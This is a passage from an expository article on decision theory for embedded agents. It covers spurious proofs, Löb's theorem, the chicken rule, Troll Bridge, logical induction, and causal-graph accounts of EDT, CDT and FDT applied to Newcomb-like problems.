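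Demski and Garrabrant compare this with a person who knows that she will take the $10. If she asks herself what would happen if she took the $5, she may give an absurd answer, such as "I'd have to be blind". This is harmless because she still rates the $5 as worse, whereas the formal agent makes its absurd prediction about the $10, the better bill.

### Why Löb's theorem holds

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that refers to itself and is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". One can build L by much the same technique that gives a program access to its own code. Three properties of provability do the rest, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls them the Löb conditions:

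- *Axiom K.* If "X implies Y" and X are both provable, so is Y.
- *Axiom 4.* If X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable.
- *Necessitation.* If the system proves X, it also proves that X is provable.

Suppose the system proves □P → P. L is equivalent to □L → P, so if L is provable, □L → P is provable too. By axiom 4, □L is also provable, so by axiom K, P is provable. Hence □L implies □P, and by our supposition □P implies P. The system therefore proves □L → P, which is equivalent to L, so it proves L. By necessitation it proves □L, and P follows.

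If P is a contradiction, "□P implies P" means that the system is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction. This is Gödel's result again, and the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* derives it from a sentence that the system, if consistent, cannot prove.

### What the failure requires

The first step of the five-and-ten argument assumes that the search finds a proof of P if one exists, which is correct only if the search is long enough. A finite search can be long enough, because a version of Löb's theorem exists for proofs of limited length.

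The argument also relies on an asymmetry in the code, which makes the agent take the $5 if its proof search succeeds and the $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant consider a more even-handed agent that looks through short proofs first and takes whichever action they show to be better. It takes the $10, since the genuine proofs for this world are very short. But if we replace the world with an equivalent program that is harder to analyze, the genuine proofs become longer while the spurious one hardly grows, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

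In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out how the order of the search determines the agent's choice. For each action, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs in order, asking an oracle whether the system can prove that the action leads to that payoff. It stores the first provable payoff for each action, then takes the action with the highest stored payoff.

Suppose the first payoff the agent checks is 5 for the $5 bill and 0 for the $10 bill. If the system proves that the agent does not take the $10, it also proves that if the agent takes the $10, the payoff is 0. The agent then stores 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill, and takes the $5. So if the system proves that the agent does not take the $10, the agent does not take the $10. By Löb's theorem, the system proves that the agent does not take the $10.

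This argument works only if the system can prove the order in which the agent searches for proofs. Otherwise, from "there is a proof that the $10 pays 0", the system could not infer "the agent finds that proof before any other about the $10". Benson-Tilsen notes that the system cannot always make this inference, since one could then prove in the same way that the agent takes the $10.

Applied to the five-and-ten problem with possible payoffs of 0, 5 and 10, Benson-Tilsen's theorem gives these results:

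| First payoff checked for the $5 bill | First payoff checked for the $10 bill | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | $5 |
| 10 | 0 | $5 |
| 0 | 5 | $10 |
| 10 | 10 | $10 |

The order in the third row works only by luck, since it favors the bill that happens to be better. Benson-Tilsen proves that an order guarantees the best action, whatever the actual payoffs are, if for every action the agent begins with a payoff at least as high as any it could possibly get.

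Someone other than the agent can also supply the spurious proof. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a 2012 post that credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious proof searcher can give the agent a valid proof that a poor action is best, and the agent makes the proof's conclusion true by accepting it.

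### The oracle and the chicken rule

In 2011, Slepnev and Nesov found a repair, which *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* presents. The agent has an oracle that tells it whether a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, can prove a given sentence. It then takes three steps:

1. If S proves "agent() is not a" for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, find for every action a a payoff u such that S proves "agent() = a implies world() = u".
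3. Return the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is the *chicken rule*, named after the game in which two drivers race towards each other to see who swerves. If the system predicts that the agent will not take an action, the agent takes it.

In Newcomb's problem, where 1 stands for taking one box and 2 for taking both, two lemmas show that this agent takes one box.

*Lemma 1. S proves that returning 1 yields 1,000,000 and that returning 2 yields 1,000.* Both proofs are short, and the bounded agent also finds them.

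*Lemma 2. S proves no other payoff for either action.* Suppose S also proved that returning 1 gives a payoff of 42. As before, two different payoffs for the same action would let S prove that agent() is not 1. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood. The same reasoning applies to returning 2, so neither case can arise if S is sound.

In the third step the agent therefore compares 1,000,000 with 1,000 and returns 1. In the five-and-ten problem it compares 10 with 5 and takes the $10.

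Slepnev originally wrote that a second payoff would make S inconsistent, but changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. S would be inconsistent only if it also proved what the agent actually returns. It cannot always do this, because it has no general way to confirm the oracle's answer that no proof exists.

The difference affects the agent's choice. Let S be Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". S is unsound, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is consistent if Peano arithmetic is. Suppose the agent applies the chicken rule to action 1 before action 2.

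- S proves that S itself is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, including "agent() is not 1".
- From the agent's code, S concludes that the chicken rule makes the agent return 1. It therefore proves "agent() is not 2".
- In reality S is consistent, so it has no proof of "agent() is not 1". The oracle reports this, and the agent goes on to check action 2.
- S does have a proof of "agent() is not 2", so the agent returns 2, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

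If S is sound, the agent returns the action that S proves optimal, whenever there is one. Slepnev offered this as a definition of an optimal decision *relative to a formal system*. The world is still deterministic, but S cannot prove which action the agent takes. If S proved that the agent takes one box, S would also prove that the agent does not take both, and the chicken rule would then make the agent take both.

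Nesov pointed out in a comment that, under the rule, S never refutes "agent() = a" for any available action a, so adding that sentence to S gives a consistent theory of what follows from a. Nesov then found this result less interesting than it had first seemed, because anyone who can locate every instance of the agent in the world could get much the same theories by replacing them all with an equivalent program that S cannot analyze.

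Benson-Tilsen also has reservations because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge, and because it is not clear whether the agent would keep the chicken rule if it could edit its own code.

The agent also needs a provable payoff for every action. If one action pays $10 when a certain undecidable sentence is true and nothing when it is false, the second step can fail, and the algorithm gives no answer. A reader suggested assigning such actions a payoff of 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work but did not want to call the result optimal. Zero is also arbitrary. If the only alternative provably pays −10, the agent will prefer the action whose payoff it cannot prove, but it might do the opposite if we added 20 to every payoff.

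Slepnev said such cases often arise in games between players with different payoffs, for which he and his colleagues had "no foothold at all". He also had no good account of the "agent simulates predictor" problem, in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent.

### Translation into provability logic

*Provability logic* studies □ on its own. Its formulas contain letters for sentences, the usual connectives such as "and" and "implies", and □. Fallenstein's 2015 tutorial *From halting oracles to modal logic* showed how to translate agents with oracles into such formulas.

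In its example, the world pays 10 if the agent takes action a1 and 5 otherwise. The agent takes a1 if the system proves that a1 leads to 10, and otherwise it takes a2. Let A stand for "the agent takes a1" and U for "the world pays 10". The two programs become

A ↔ □(A → U) and U ↔ A.

Replacing U with A in the first formula gives A ↔ □(A → A). Since A → A is provable, A is true, so the agent takes a1 and gets 10.

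The formula for A refers to A itself, but only inside a box, because the agent can only ask what is provable about the world that contains it. A theorem of provability logic therefore guarantees a solution that does not mention A, and all solutions are provably equivalent. The world can run the agent, so A may appear outside a box in the formula for U. Fallenstein believed that finding and evaluating the solutions are both mechanical tasks. If so, an ordinary computer could determine what the oracle agent does, although it could not run that agent.

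The translation also shows how Löb's theorem can help an agent. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) studies players that read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. When FairBot plays against itself, the sentence C, "FairBot cooperates", satisfies C ↔ □C. The system therefore proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem it proves C, so both copies cooperate. They do not defect, though mutual defection might have seemed equally consistent, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and not on a proof of defection.

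Modal versions of UDT have no chicken rule in their code. The agent collects every pair of an action and an outcome for which the system proves that the action leads to the outcome. It then takes the action paired with the best outcome, or a default action if there are no pairs. To see whether it can really do without the rule, suppose that the system proves the agent does not take some action a. Then it also proves that a leads to the best outcome on the list, because a false premise implies everything. There are two cases:

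- The agent takes a. The system has then proved a falsehood, which is impossible if it is sound.
- The agent takes another action that the system has also paired with the best outcome. If the system is sound, the agent really gets that outcome.

So either the agent gets the best possible outcome, or the system never proves that the agent avoids an action. The code needs no separate chicken rule because the comparison has the same effect. Soares and Fallenstein give essentially this argument for their program, which looks for proofs of the best outcome first. Benson-Tilsen's condition on the search order works the same way.

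A modal agent can find a spurious proof. Suppose the only outcomes on the list are $5 and $10, and the agent breaks ties in favor of the $10 bill. The system can then prove that the agent takes the $10, and therefore also that taking the $5 would pay $10. This does no harm, because the agent already gets the best outcome.

### Attempts to do without an oracle

No computer can implement the oracle, since no program can decide in general whether a sentence has a proof. A proposal from 2023 combines the chicken rule with an ordinary search. For each action a, the agent searches proofs in order of length until it finds one that gives a payoff for a. If it first finds a proof that it will not take a, it takes a immediately.

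If the agent finds a payoff for a after searching proofs up to length n, no proof up to that length can show that the agent does not take a. If there were one, the agent would have returned a, and Peano arithmetic could prove this because the run is finite. Peano arithmetic would then be inconsistent. This argument therefore assumes only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, whereas the argument for the oracle agent assumes that it is sound.

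The guarantee covers only the proofs that the agent has searched. A spurious payoff can still mislead it if the proof of that payoff is shorter than any proof that the agent avoids a. The proposal is to search somewhat further for such a refutation, for example to length n + 100. Proofs of the spurious payoff and the correct payoff together yield a refutation, but it may be about as long as the two proofs combined. The extra margin therefore has to cover the correct proof, whose length depends on the world, which makes the margin another form of Slepnev's "magic constant". The search also never ends if some action has no provable payoff.

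*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* attributes the mistake to what the agent infers from its own choice. It argues that the payoff assigned to an untaken action should not depend on anything the agent learns from imagining that it had reason to take that action.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* instead changes the logic. It shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, satisfy all three Löb conditions and become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. It offers two replacements, LSED^R and LSED^S, in which Löb's theorem does not cause this problem. Both model only knowledge and belief, so a decision theory built on them would still have to define the value of an action the agent does not take. An agent that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic cannot drop one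 of the Löb conditions, because provability in that system satisfies all three.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule protects an agent from proofs about its own output. *Troll Bridge*, in which Abram Demski presents results that are mostly due to Sam Eisenstat, turns the agent's reasoning about its own soundness against it. An agent can cross a bridge or take a worse route through a stream. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, the payoffs are:

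| | Peano arithmetic is consistent | Peano arithmetic is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | +10 | −10 |
| Do not cross | 0 | 0 |

The agent collects all provable payoffs, takes the action with the highest one, and breaks ties by not crossing. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument takes place within Peano arithmetic:

1. Suppose that B is provable and that the agent crosses.
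2. The agent can prove that not crossing pays 0. Since it crosses, its code implies that it has also proved a higher payoff for crossing, which must be +10.
3. Peano arithmetic therefore proves two different payoffs for crossing, and so proves that the agent does not cross. It can also prove that the agent does cross, by following the agent's reasons for doing so. It is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
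5. So if B is provable, B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is provable.

The agent finds the proof of B, compares −10 with 0, and stays off the bridge.

Demski does not object to that choice in itself, because an agent that relies on proofs cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, but does object to the agent's reason for it. The agent ought to be unsure whether the bridge would survive, but it is certain that the bridge would not. It reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world with much the same structure, in which a provable payoff of 0 conflicts with an intuitive payoff of 10.

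One commenter thought it sane for the agent to reason that if it crosses, it must have proved its own consistency, so it is inconsistent and had better not cross. Demski replied that a chess player evaluating a move has to consider its consequences without assuming that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise she might avoid a move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because she avoids it.

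Demski compares the problem to the smoking example. The proof-based agent avoids crossing because crossing would be evidence of bad logic, much as EDT avoids smoking because smoking is evidence of the gene. Both evaluate an action by adding it to what they already know and seeing what follows.

The chicken rule leaves the agent open to Troll Bridge, but removing it without an equivalent replacement brings back ordinary spurious proofs, which are far more common than trolls. Another commenter objected that the argument depends on the details of the agent's code, but Demski answered that one can adapt the troll to match a modified agent. Demski leaves open the possibility that the problem is too hard and that any agent of this kind will be vulnerable to it.

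### Why probabilities do not remove the difficulty

Letting the agent be less than certain does not by itself solve the problem. The earlier agent was 99% confident in two true implications, yet it returned 2 for a payoff of 5 when returning 1 would have yielded 1,000.

Confidence of this kind is easy to come by. An implication is false only if its premise is true and its conclusion is false, so

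P(X implies Y) = 1 − P(X and not Y), which is at least 1 − P(X).

If the agent assigns a probability of 1% to returning 1, then every implication that starts with "agent() = 1" has a probability of at least 99%, whatever payoff it mentions. All of these implications are true if the agent returns 2. The agent's probabilities for them can therefore be accurate without containing any information about the payoff of returning 1.

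Conditional probability is better, because P(world() = 1,000 | agent() = 1) depends only on how the agent divides that 1% among the possible payoffs. In this simple world, the agent can use a short proof from the code of world() to assign the whole 1% to a payoff of 1,000. In a more complicated world there may be no such proof, and an agent that never returns 1 gets no observations to correct a wrong division. If the agent becomes certain that it will not return 1, the conditional probability is 0/0.

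The probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule is to take any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one framework for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal. Demski's probabilistic version of Troll Bridge uses the same rule. The agent's probability function assigns zero to anything that logic refutes, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because "cross" had probability zero.

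Suppose it is provable that crossing has payoff −10. The expected payoff of crossing is then −10, so if the agent crosses, it does so only because of the rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing has payoff −10. The agent is then certain that crossing will cause an explosion, however unlikely it would otherwise have thought a flaw in its logic. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion had payoff −0.000001 and a safe crossing had payoff 10, which seems clearly mistaken.

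Another remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent sometimes takes an action at random. Every action then has a positive probability, and the agent eventually sees what each one leads to. In Newcomb's problem, the result depends on whether the agent and the predictor's copy of it share their randomness. Suppose that both normally return "both boxes", and that each independently returns "one box" 1% of the time. The opaque box then has a 1% chance of being full whatever the agent does, so taking one box is worth $10,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, as CDT would calculate. If the agent and the copy always explore together, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000. Slepnev objected that sharing randomness amounts to telling the agent where its copies are, when it was supposed to find them itself.

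### What logical induction offers and lacks

Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* defines logical uncertainty as probabilistic uncertainty about what one's beliefs imply. Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016) uses the 10^100th digit of π as an example. The digit is a mathematical fact, but anyone who has not computed it can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10.

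Logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns such probabilities. It treats sentences as bets on a market and sets their prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited gains while risking only a limited amount. The prices serve as probabilities and improve as the algorithm finds more proofs. An agent that uses them can have sensible expectations about a program long before it can prove what the program returns, and it can be unsure of its own output. This provides much of what Dai wanted from "mathematical intuition".

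Probabilities also help with the related problem of whether an agent can trust its successors. An agent that must *prove* that a later version of itself will act well runs into Löb's theorem, and Stuart Armstrong observed that agents who reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which several versions of UDT would preserve their own properties over time. These results do not by themselves define the value of an action the agent rejects.

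Logical induction has no special treatment for such actions. Traders can bet on the payoff from taking the $10, but if the agent never takes it, the bet is never settled and a bad price can persist. According to a comment on *Approaching logical probability*, a deeper problem is that the agent's decision determines some of the logical facts that the probabilities are about. The correct probabilities therefore depend on what the agent will do with them, and self-fulfilling beliefs become possible again.

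Exploration would settle the bets, but Demski argues that even an exploring agent based on logical induction fails at Troll Bridge if the troll also punishes random crossings. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 each time, but eventually it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. Demski leaves out the details of that proof, and some readers doubt that the argument applies to agents that can find only finitely many proofs.

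Even without a troll, an agent can learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may excuse it as an anomaly, and the agent learns that it gains by stealing. If it then makes stealing its normal behavior, the interviewer will see this in the code and not hire it.

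## A decision as an intervention in a causal graph

An agent that relies on proofs or exploration has to work out what depends on its act, and it can reach false conclusions about acts it never takes. Another approach gives the agent these dependencies in advance as a causal graph and defines "if the agent did a" as an operation on the graph. This operation gives a value even to an act the agent is certain to reject. The value depends on which arrows the graph contains and which node represents the decision.

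### Causal graphs and the do-operation

A *causal graph* consists of variables, called nodes, and arrows that run from causes to effects without forming cycles. The *parents* of a node are the nodes with arrows into it. Each node has a probability distribution over its values, given the values of its parents. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any complete assignment of values. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard theory.

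Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a graph with three nodes. A hidden state s points to the agent's action a and to the outcome e, and a also points to e. The probabilities therefore multiply as

P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

An *intervention*, written do(a), sets the action by hand. It deletes the factor P(a | s), which describes the usual causes of the action, and keeps the other two. In the diagram, the arrow from s to a disappears. Conditioning on the action and intervening on it then differ only in the probability they give to the hidden state:

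P(e | a) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(e | do(a)) = Σ P(e | s, a) × P(s)

EDT uses the first formula and CDT the second. For example, suppose a parasite makes people ill and fond of cats. Half the population has the parasite. Infected people pet a kitten with probability 0.8 and healthy people with probability 0.2. Petting a kitten adds 1 to utility and the illness subtracts 10.

| | P(infected), petting | P(infected), not petting | Value of petting | Value of not petting |
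|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning (EDT) | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7 | −2 |
| Intervening (CDT) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −4 | −5 |

EDT leaves the kitten alone, and CDT pets it. Altair shows that in any problem of this kind, an EDT agent indulges only if the ratio of pleasure to harm exceeds the difference in the probability of illness between those who indulge and those who don't. Here the ratio is 0.1 and the difference is 0.6. For a CDT agent any pleasure is enough, because the intervention makes the difference zero.

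McCarthy and Hayes had much the same idea when they cut an automaton's output line to find out what it "can" do. The causal graph adds probabilities and explicitly shows what lies on each side of the cut.

### Newcomb's problem as a graph

Yudkowsky and Soares draw Newcomb's problem as a graph with the agent's predisposition at the top, pointing to the act and to the prediction. Another node, which represents whether the predictor is right this time (probability 0.99), also points to the prediction. The prediction points to the content of the opaque box, and the act and the content both point to the payoff. No arrow connects the act and the prediction, but they are correlated because the predisposition causes both.

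If we condition on taking one box, the agent probably has a one-boxing predisposition, so the box is probably full. This evidential calculation gives expected payoffs of $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. If we instead intervene on the act, we remove the arrow from the predisposition to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about anything that came before it. The probability that the box is full is then the same for both acts, so taking both is worth $1,000 more, as in Lewis's version of CDT.

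One-boxers and two-boxers can thus agree on every arrow and still disagree about the choice. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue instead that the two sides have different graphs in mind. Let y be the choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to factor their joint probability:

- *The one-boxer's game:* P(y, g) = P(y) × P(g | y). The agent sets P(y), and the predictor sets P(g | y), which is its accuracy.
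- *The two-boxer's game:* P(y, g) = P(g) × P(y | g). The predictor sets P(g), and the agent sets P(y | g), which it makes the same for every g because it doesn't know the prediction.

Each side correctly maximizes its expected payoff in its own game, but nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the agent takes both boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the prediction is. Choice and prediction are then independent, so the predictor forecasts "both" with some probability r regardless of what the agent does. The predictor is right with probability r when the agent takes both boxes and with probability 1 − r when the agent takes one. These probabilities sum to 1, so they cannot both be 0.99, or even 0.51. The conflict disappears only if the agent is certain to make one particular choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's problem is incomplete until somebody specifies the game, and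 that the predictor's exact accuracy is irrelevant.

Their proof shows that the two assumptions cannot both describe the actual distribution of choices and predictions. But CDT does not need the second assumption to describe that distribution. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graph, the act and the prediction match 99% of the time and become independent only under the intervention, which describes a hypothetical case. Both recommendations follow from that graph without contradiction, so the dispute over which hypothetical case should guide the choice remains.

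### Agents that act more than once

Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to an agent that alternates between acting and observing. The agent is part of its environment, and the hidden state includes facts about the agent that it doesn't know, such as whether it has the parasite. That state can influence every action and percept. The agent's model of all this includes probabilities for its own future actions. The model must give every action a positive probability to avoid division by zero, even if the agent follows a fixed policy.

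EDT has two natural extensions. The *action-evidential* version predicts the next percept by conditioning on the past and the next action. The *policy-evidential* version also conditions on the later actions that the agent's policy will prescribe. CDT has only one extension, because intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next percept as intervening on the next action alone. Neither intervention provides evidence about the hidden state.

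A second parasite example distinguishes the two evidential versions. The agent is infected with probability 0.5 and first decides whether to see a doctor, which cures the parasite but lowers its utility by 4. If it skips the doctor, it always meets a kitten if healthy, but only with probability 0.2 if infected. The other numbers are as before. An evidential agent that meets a kitten does better not to pet it, so the first choice is between seeing the doctor, worth −4, and skipping the doctor and not petting any kitten.

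For the action-evidential agent, skipping the doctor is no evidence about the parasite. The probability of meeting no kitten is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and in that case the agent is infected and loses 10. With probability 0.6 it meets a kitten, and once it has left the kitten alone its probability of infection is only 1/21. Skipping the doctor is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (1/21) × (−10) ≈ −4.3,

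and the agent sees the doctor. The policy-evidential agent also counts its future restraint as evidence. This lowers the probability of meeting no kitten to 10/31, which makes skipping the doctor worth about −3.5, so it stays at home.

The second result depends on the model including a second choice even for an agent that meets no kitten. This choice has no effect, but the model assigns probability 1/2 to the action the agent's policy prescribes there, so conditioning on the policy halves the weight of the cases without a kitten. Without this choice, those cases would always fit the policy, the value of skipping the doctor would fall to about −5.1, and both agents would see the doctor.

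Two variants of Newcomb's problem show how timing affects each theory's choices. In the first, before the prediction is made, a CDT agent can sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. It will pay $300,000 to sign, because it will then take one box and end up with $700,000. An evidential agent doesn't need the contract, but in the second variant it will refuse a free look into the opaque box, because after looking it would take both boxes.

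Everitt and colleagues consider neither theory adequate for an embedded agent. If an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a program with the same source code, the two moves must match, but their causal graphs leave out this logical connection.

### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT) adds the missing connection as a node. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a graph to contain variables for the results of computations, such as the value of 6288 + 1048. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will agree on that sum although neither influences the other. The graph represents this with a node for the sum and arrows from it to both displays. One such node, F, represents the output of the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, F replaces the predisposition and has arrows to the act and the prediction.

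An FDT agent intervenes on F and not on the act. If P is its probability distribution, G its graph, x its observation and V the payoff, then

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(F_x = a)).

E is the expected value, and F_x is the node for FDT's output on inputs P, G and x. The graph G thus contains a node whose name refers to G. This is harmless because quining lets a program contain a description of itself, and the agent can have a node for F_x without knowing its value.

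Setting F to "one box" makes the agent take one box and makes the probability of a full box 0.99, for an expected $990,000. Setting F to "both boxes" lowers that probability to 0.01, for an expected $11,000. An FDT agent therefore takes one box.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an FDT agent evaluates taking both boxes by supposing that its decision function returns "both boxes". Under that supposition the prediction is different too, and the opaque box is probably empty. This is their answer to the objection that an agent that knows it follows FDT is almost certain to take one box, is therefore 99% sure that the opaque box is full, and so should take the extra $1,000 as well. The agent never considers a case in which its function returns one thing and a good prediction of that function returned another. This doesn't require it to believe that a signal travels back in time.

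FDT also treats observations differently. A CDT agent that observes x conditions on x, while an FDT agent switches to the node F_x. The difference matters in a version of Newcomb's problem, due to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing it there. An agent that sees two full boxes has two options:

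| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
|---|---|---|
| EDT and CDT, given a full box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT, setting the output for "full" | $990,010 | $11,000 |

The FDT figures assume that the agent takes both boxes whenever the million is missing. The agent leaves behind $1,000 that it can see because, if its function had returned "both", the box would probably have been empty. Most people find this choice strange. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a driver rescues someone from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once they reach town. The two problems have the same structure, yet many people think he should pay.

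Under the formula, the agent chooses one output for one observation, as in Dai's first version of UDT. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy.

### Where functional and evidential theory part

FDT and EDT give the same numbers in the original Newcomb's problem but differ on the *smoking lesion*, which is the smoking example Pollock used with a lesion in place of the gene. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion get cancer with probability 0.99 and people without it with probability 0.01. Smoking is worth $1,000 to those who love it, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

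EDT's calculation is the same as in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so an EDT agent refrains, while a CDT agent smokes. FDT needs a different graph because the lesion, unlike Newcomb's predictor, does not respond to what the agent's function returns. Since the lesion works by changing what the agent enjoys, there are two decision functions, one for people who love smoking and one for people who slightly dislike it. The lesion determines which function controls the act, and the agent cannot tell which one it is running.

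An agent who loves smoking intervenes on the output of the first function. No arrow leads from there to the lesion, which keeps its probability p. If q is the probability that the second function returns "smoke", the two values are

smoke: p × 11,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000 × q)

refrain: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × (990,000 + 1,000 × q)

Smoking is better by p × $1,000, so FDT smokes.

The example is weak because it requires an agent that does not know its own tastes. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT avoids such mistakes if the agent knows itself well enough. An agent that notices its craving already has the evidence that smoking would provide. A population of EDT agents would not smoke, which would remove the correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend that philosophers abandon the problem.

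Soares and Fallenstein describe a case in which self-knowledge does not help. An agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. She then asks the agent for $100 million, but only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Her message explains all this.

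An EDT agent that receives the message pays, because it reasons that paying means there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and a loss of $150 million. A CDT agent refuses, because the scandal is not an effect of its act in the causal graph. An FDT agent also refuses, but it considers a different hypothetical case, in which its function returns "pay". The message would then arrive more often, but the scandal would be no less likely. An agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that refuses.

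The three theories differ in which node they vary and whether they cut it off from its causes:

| Theory | Node for the decision | Operation | What varies with the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | The act | Condition on it; cut nothing | Everything correlated with the act |
| CDT | The act | Cut it off from its causes and set it | The effects of the act |
| FDT | The output of the decision function | Cut it off from its causes and set it | The act, predictions of it, and the effects of both |

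In Newcomb's problem, no arrows point to the function node, so intervening on it removes none. Conditioning on the node would give the same numbers, as long as both outputs have positive probability. FDT takes one box there because its graph includes this extra node.

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT goes wrong by cutting too much of the causal graph. They illustrate this with a story in which Death, a perfect predictor, will be waiting tomorrow in whichever city a traveler chooses. Survival is worth $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Under CDT, a traveler who expects to stay should flee, and one who expects to flee should stay. In one proposed remedy, he settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, where both options look equally good. He then acts as if he had about an even chance of survival, although he knows he has none. He would not pay $1 for a truly random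 coin that Death cannot predict, although it would give him a real 50% chance of survival. An FDT agent stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that in this problem every choice turns out to be a mistake.

### Decision rules with their own nodes

Yudkowsky and Soares add a predisposition to one graph and a function node to another. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* offers a systematic way to add such nodes. In a *mechanised* causal graph, each ordinary variable has an additional parent, its mechanism, which sets how the variable responds to its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's *decision rule*, which is its policy if it makes only one decision. In Newcomb's problem, the rule R points to the act D and to the mechanism of the prediction. If U is the utility and Obs is what the agent observes, the theories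 maximize:

- EDT: E(U | D = d, Obs)
- CDT: E(U | do(D = d), Obs)
- FDT: E(U | do(R = r))

FDT differs from CDT in two ways here. It chooses a rule without conditioning on the observation, which makes it updateless, and its arrows can stand for logical as well as physical dependence. The second difference matters when two players with the same source code play the Prisoner's Dilemma. If we intervene on the physical result of compiling one player's code, the other player's policy stays as it was. If we change how the code compiles everywhere, both policies change. Combining the two differences in every possible way gives six theories:

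| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both | Both | Defect |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent that follows an updateless causal theory takes one box in Newcomb's problem even if the graph has no logical arrows, because its decision rule exists before the prediction and physically influences it. A two-boxer can reply that an agent who starts deliberating after the prediction can no longer choose the rule it had beforehand.

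Making the prediction depend on the rule also prevents a contradiction. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor forecasts the act itself. An agent that takes one box only when the million is missing will then falsify every prediction. In the graph, the act and the prediction depend on each other, forming a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain. The loop disappears if the predictor forecasts only what the agent's rule prescribes when the box is full.

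### Who draws the graph?

All of these definitions take a graph as given, and drawing one is hard even for CDT. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a detailed model of a computer contains transistors but no node labeled "act", so the modeler has to decide which parts to combine into one. The modeler also has to decide how much uncertainty to put in the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that some of it can be moved into the environment's randomness without changing the probability of anything the agent observes. This can change how a CDT agent behaves, though it doesn't affect evidential agents. If only one hidden state remains, the CDT agent behaves exactly like the action-evidential agent. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding where the uncertainty belongs.

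A researcher could identify ordinary causal effects by randomly assigning acts to many similar agents and recording their payoffs, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments. For EDT, observing what such agents do and receive is enough. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds no corresponding procedure for logical arrows, even in principle, because nobody knows how to make a program return a different output everywhere and observe the result. It suggests that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs no logical arrows and seems to disagree with FDT only on doubtful problems like the smoking lesion.

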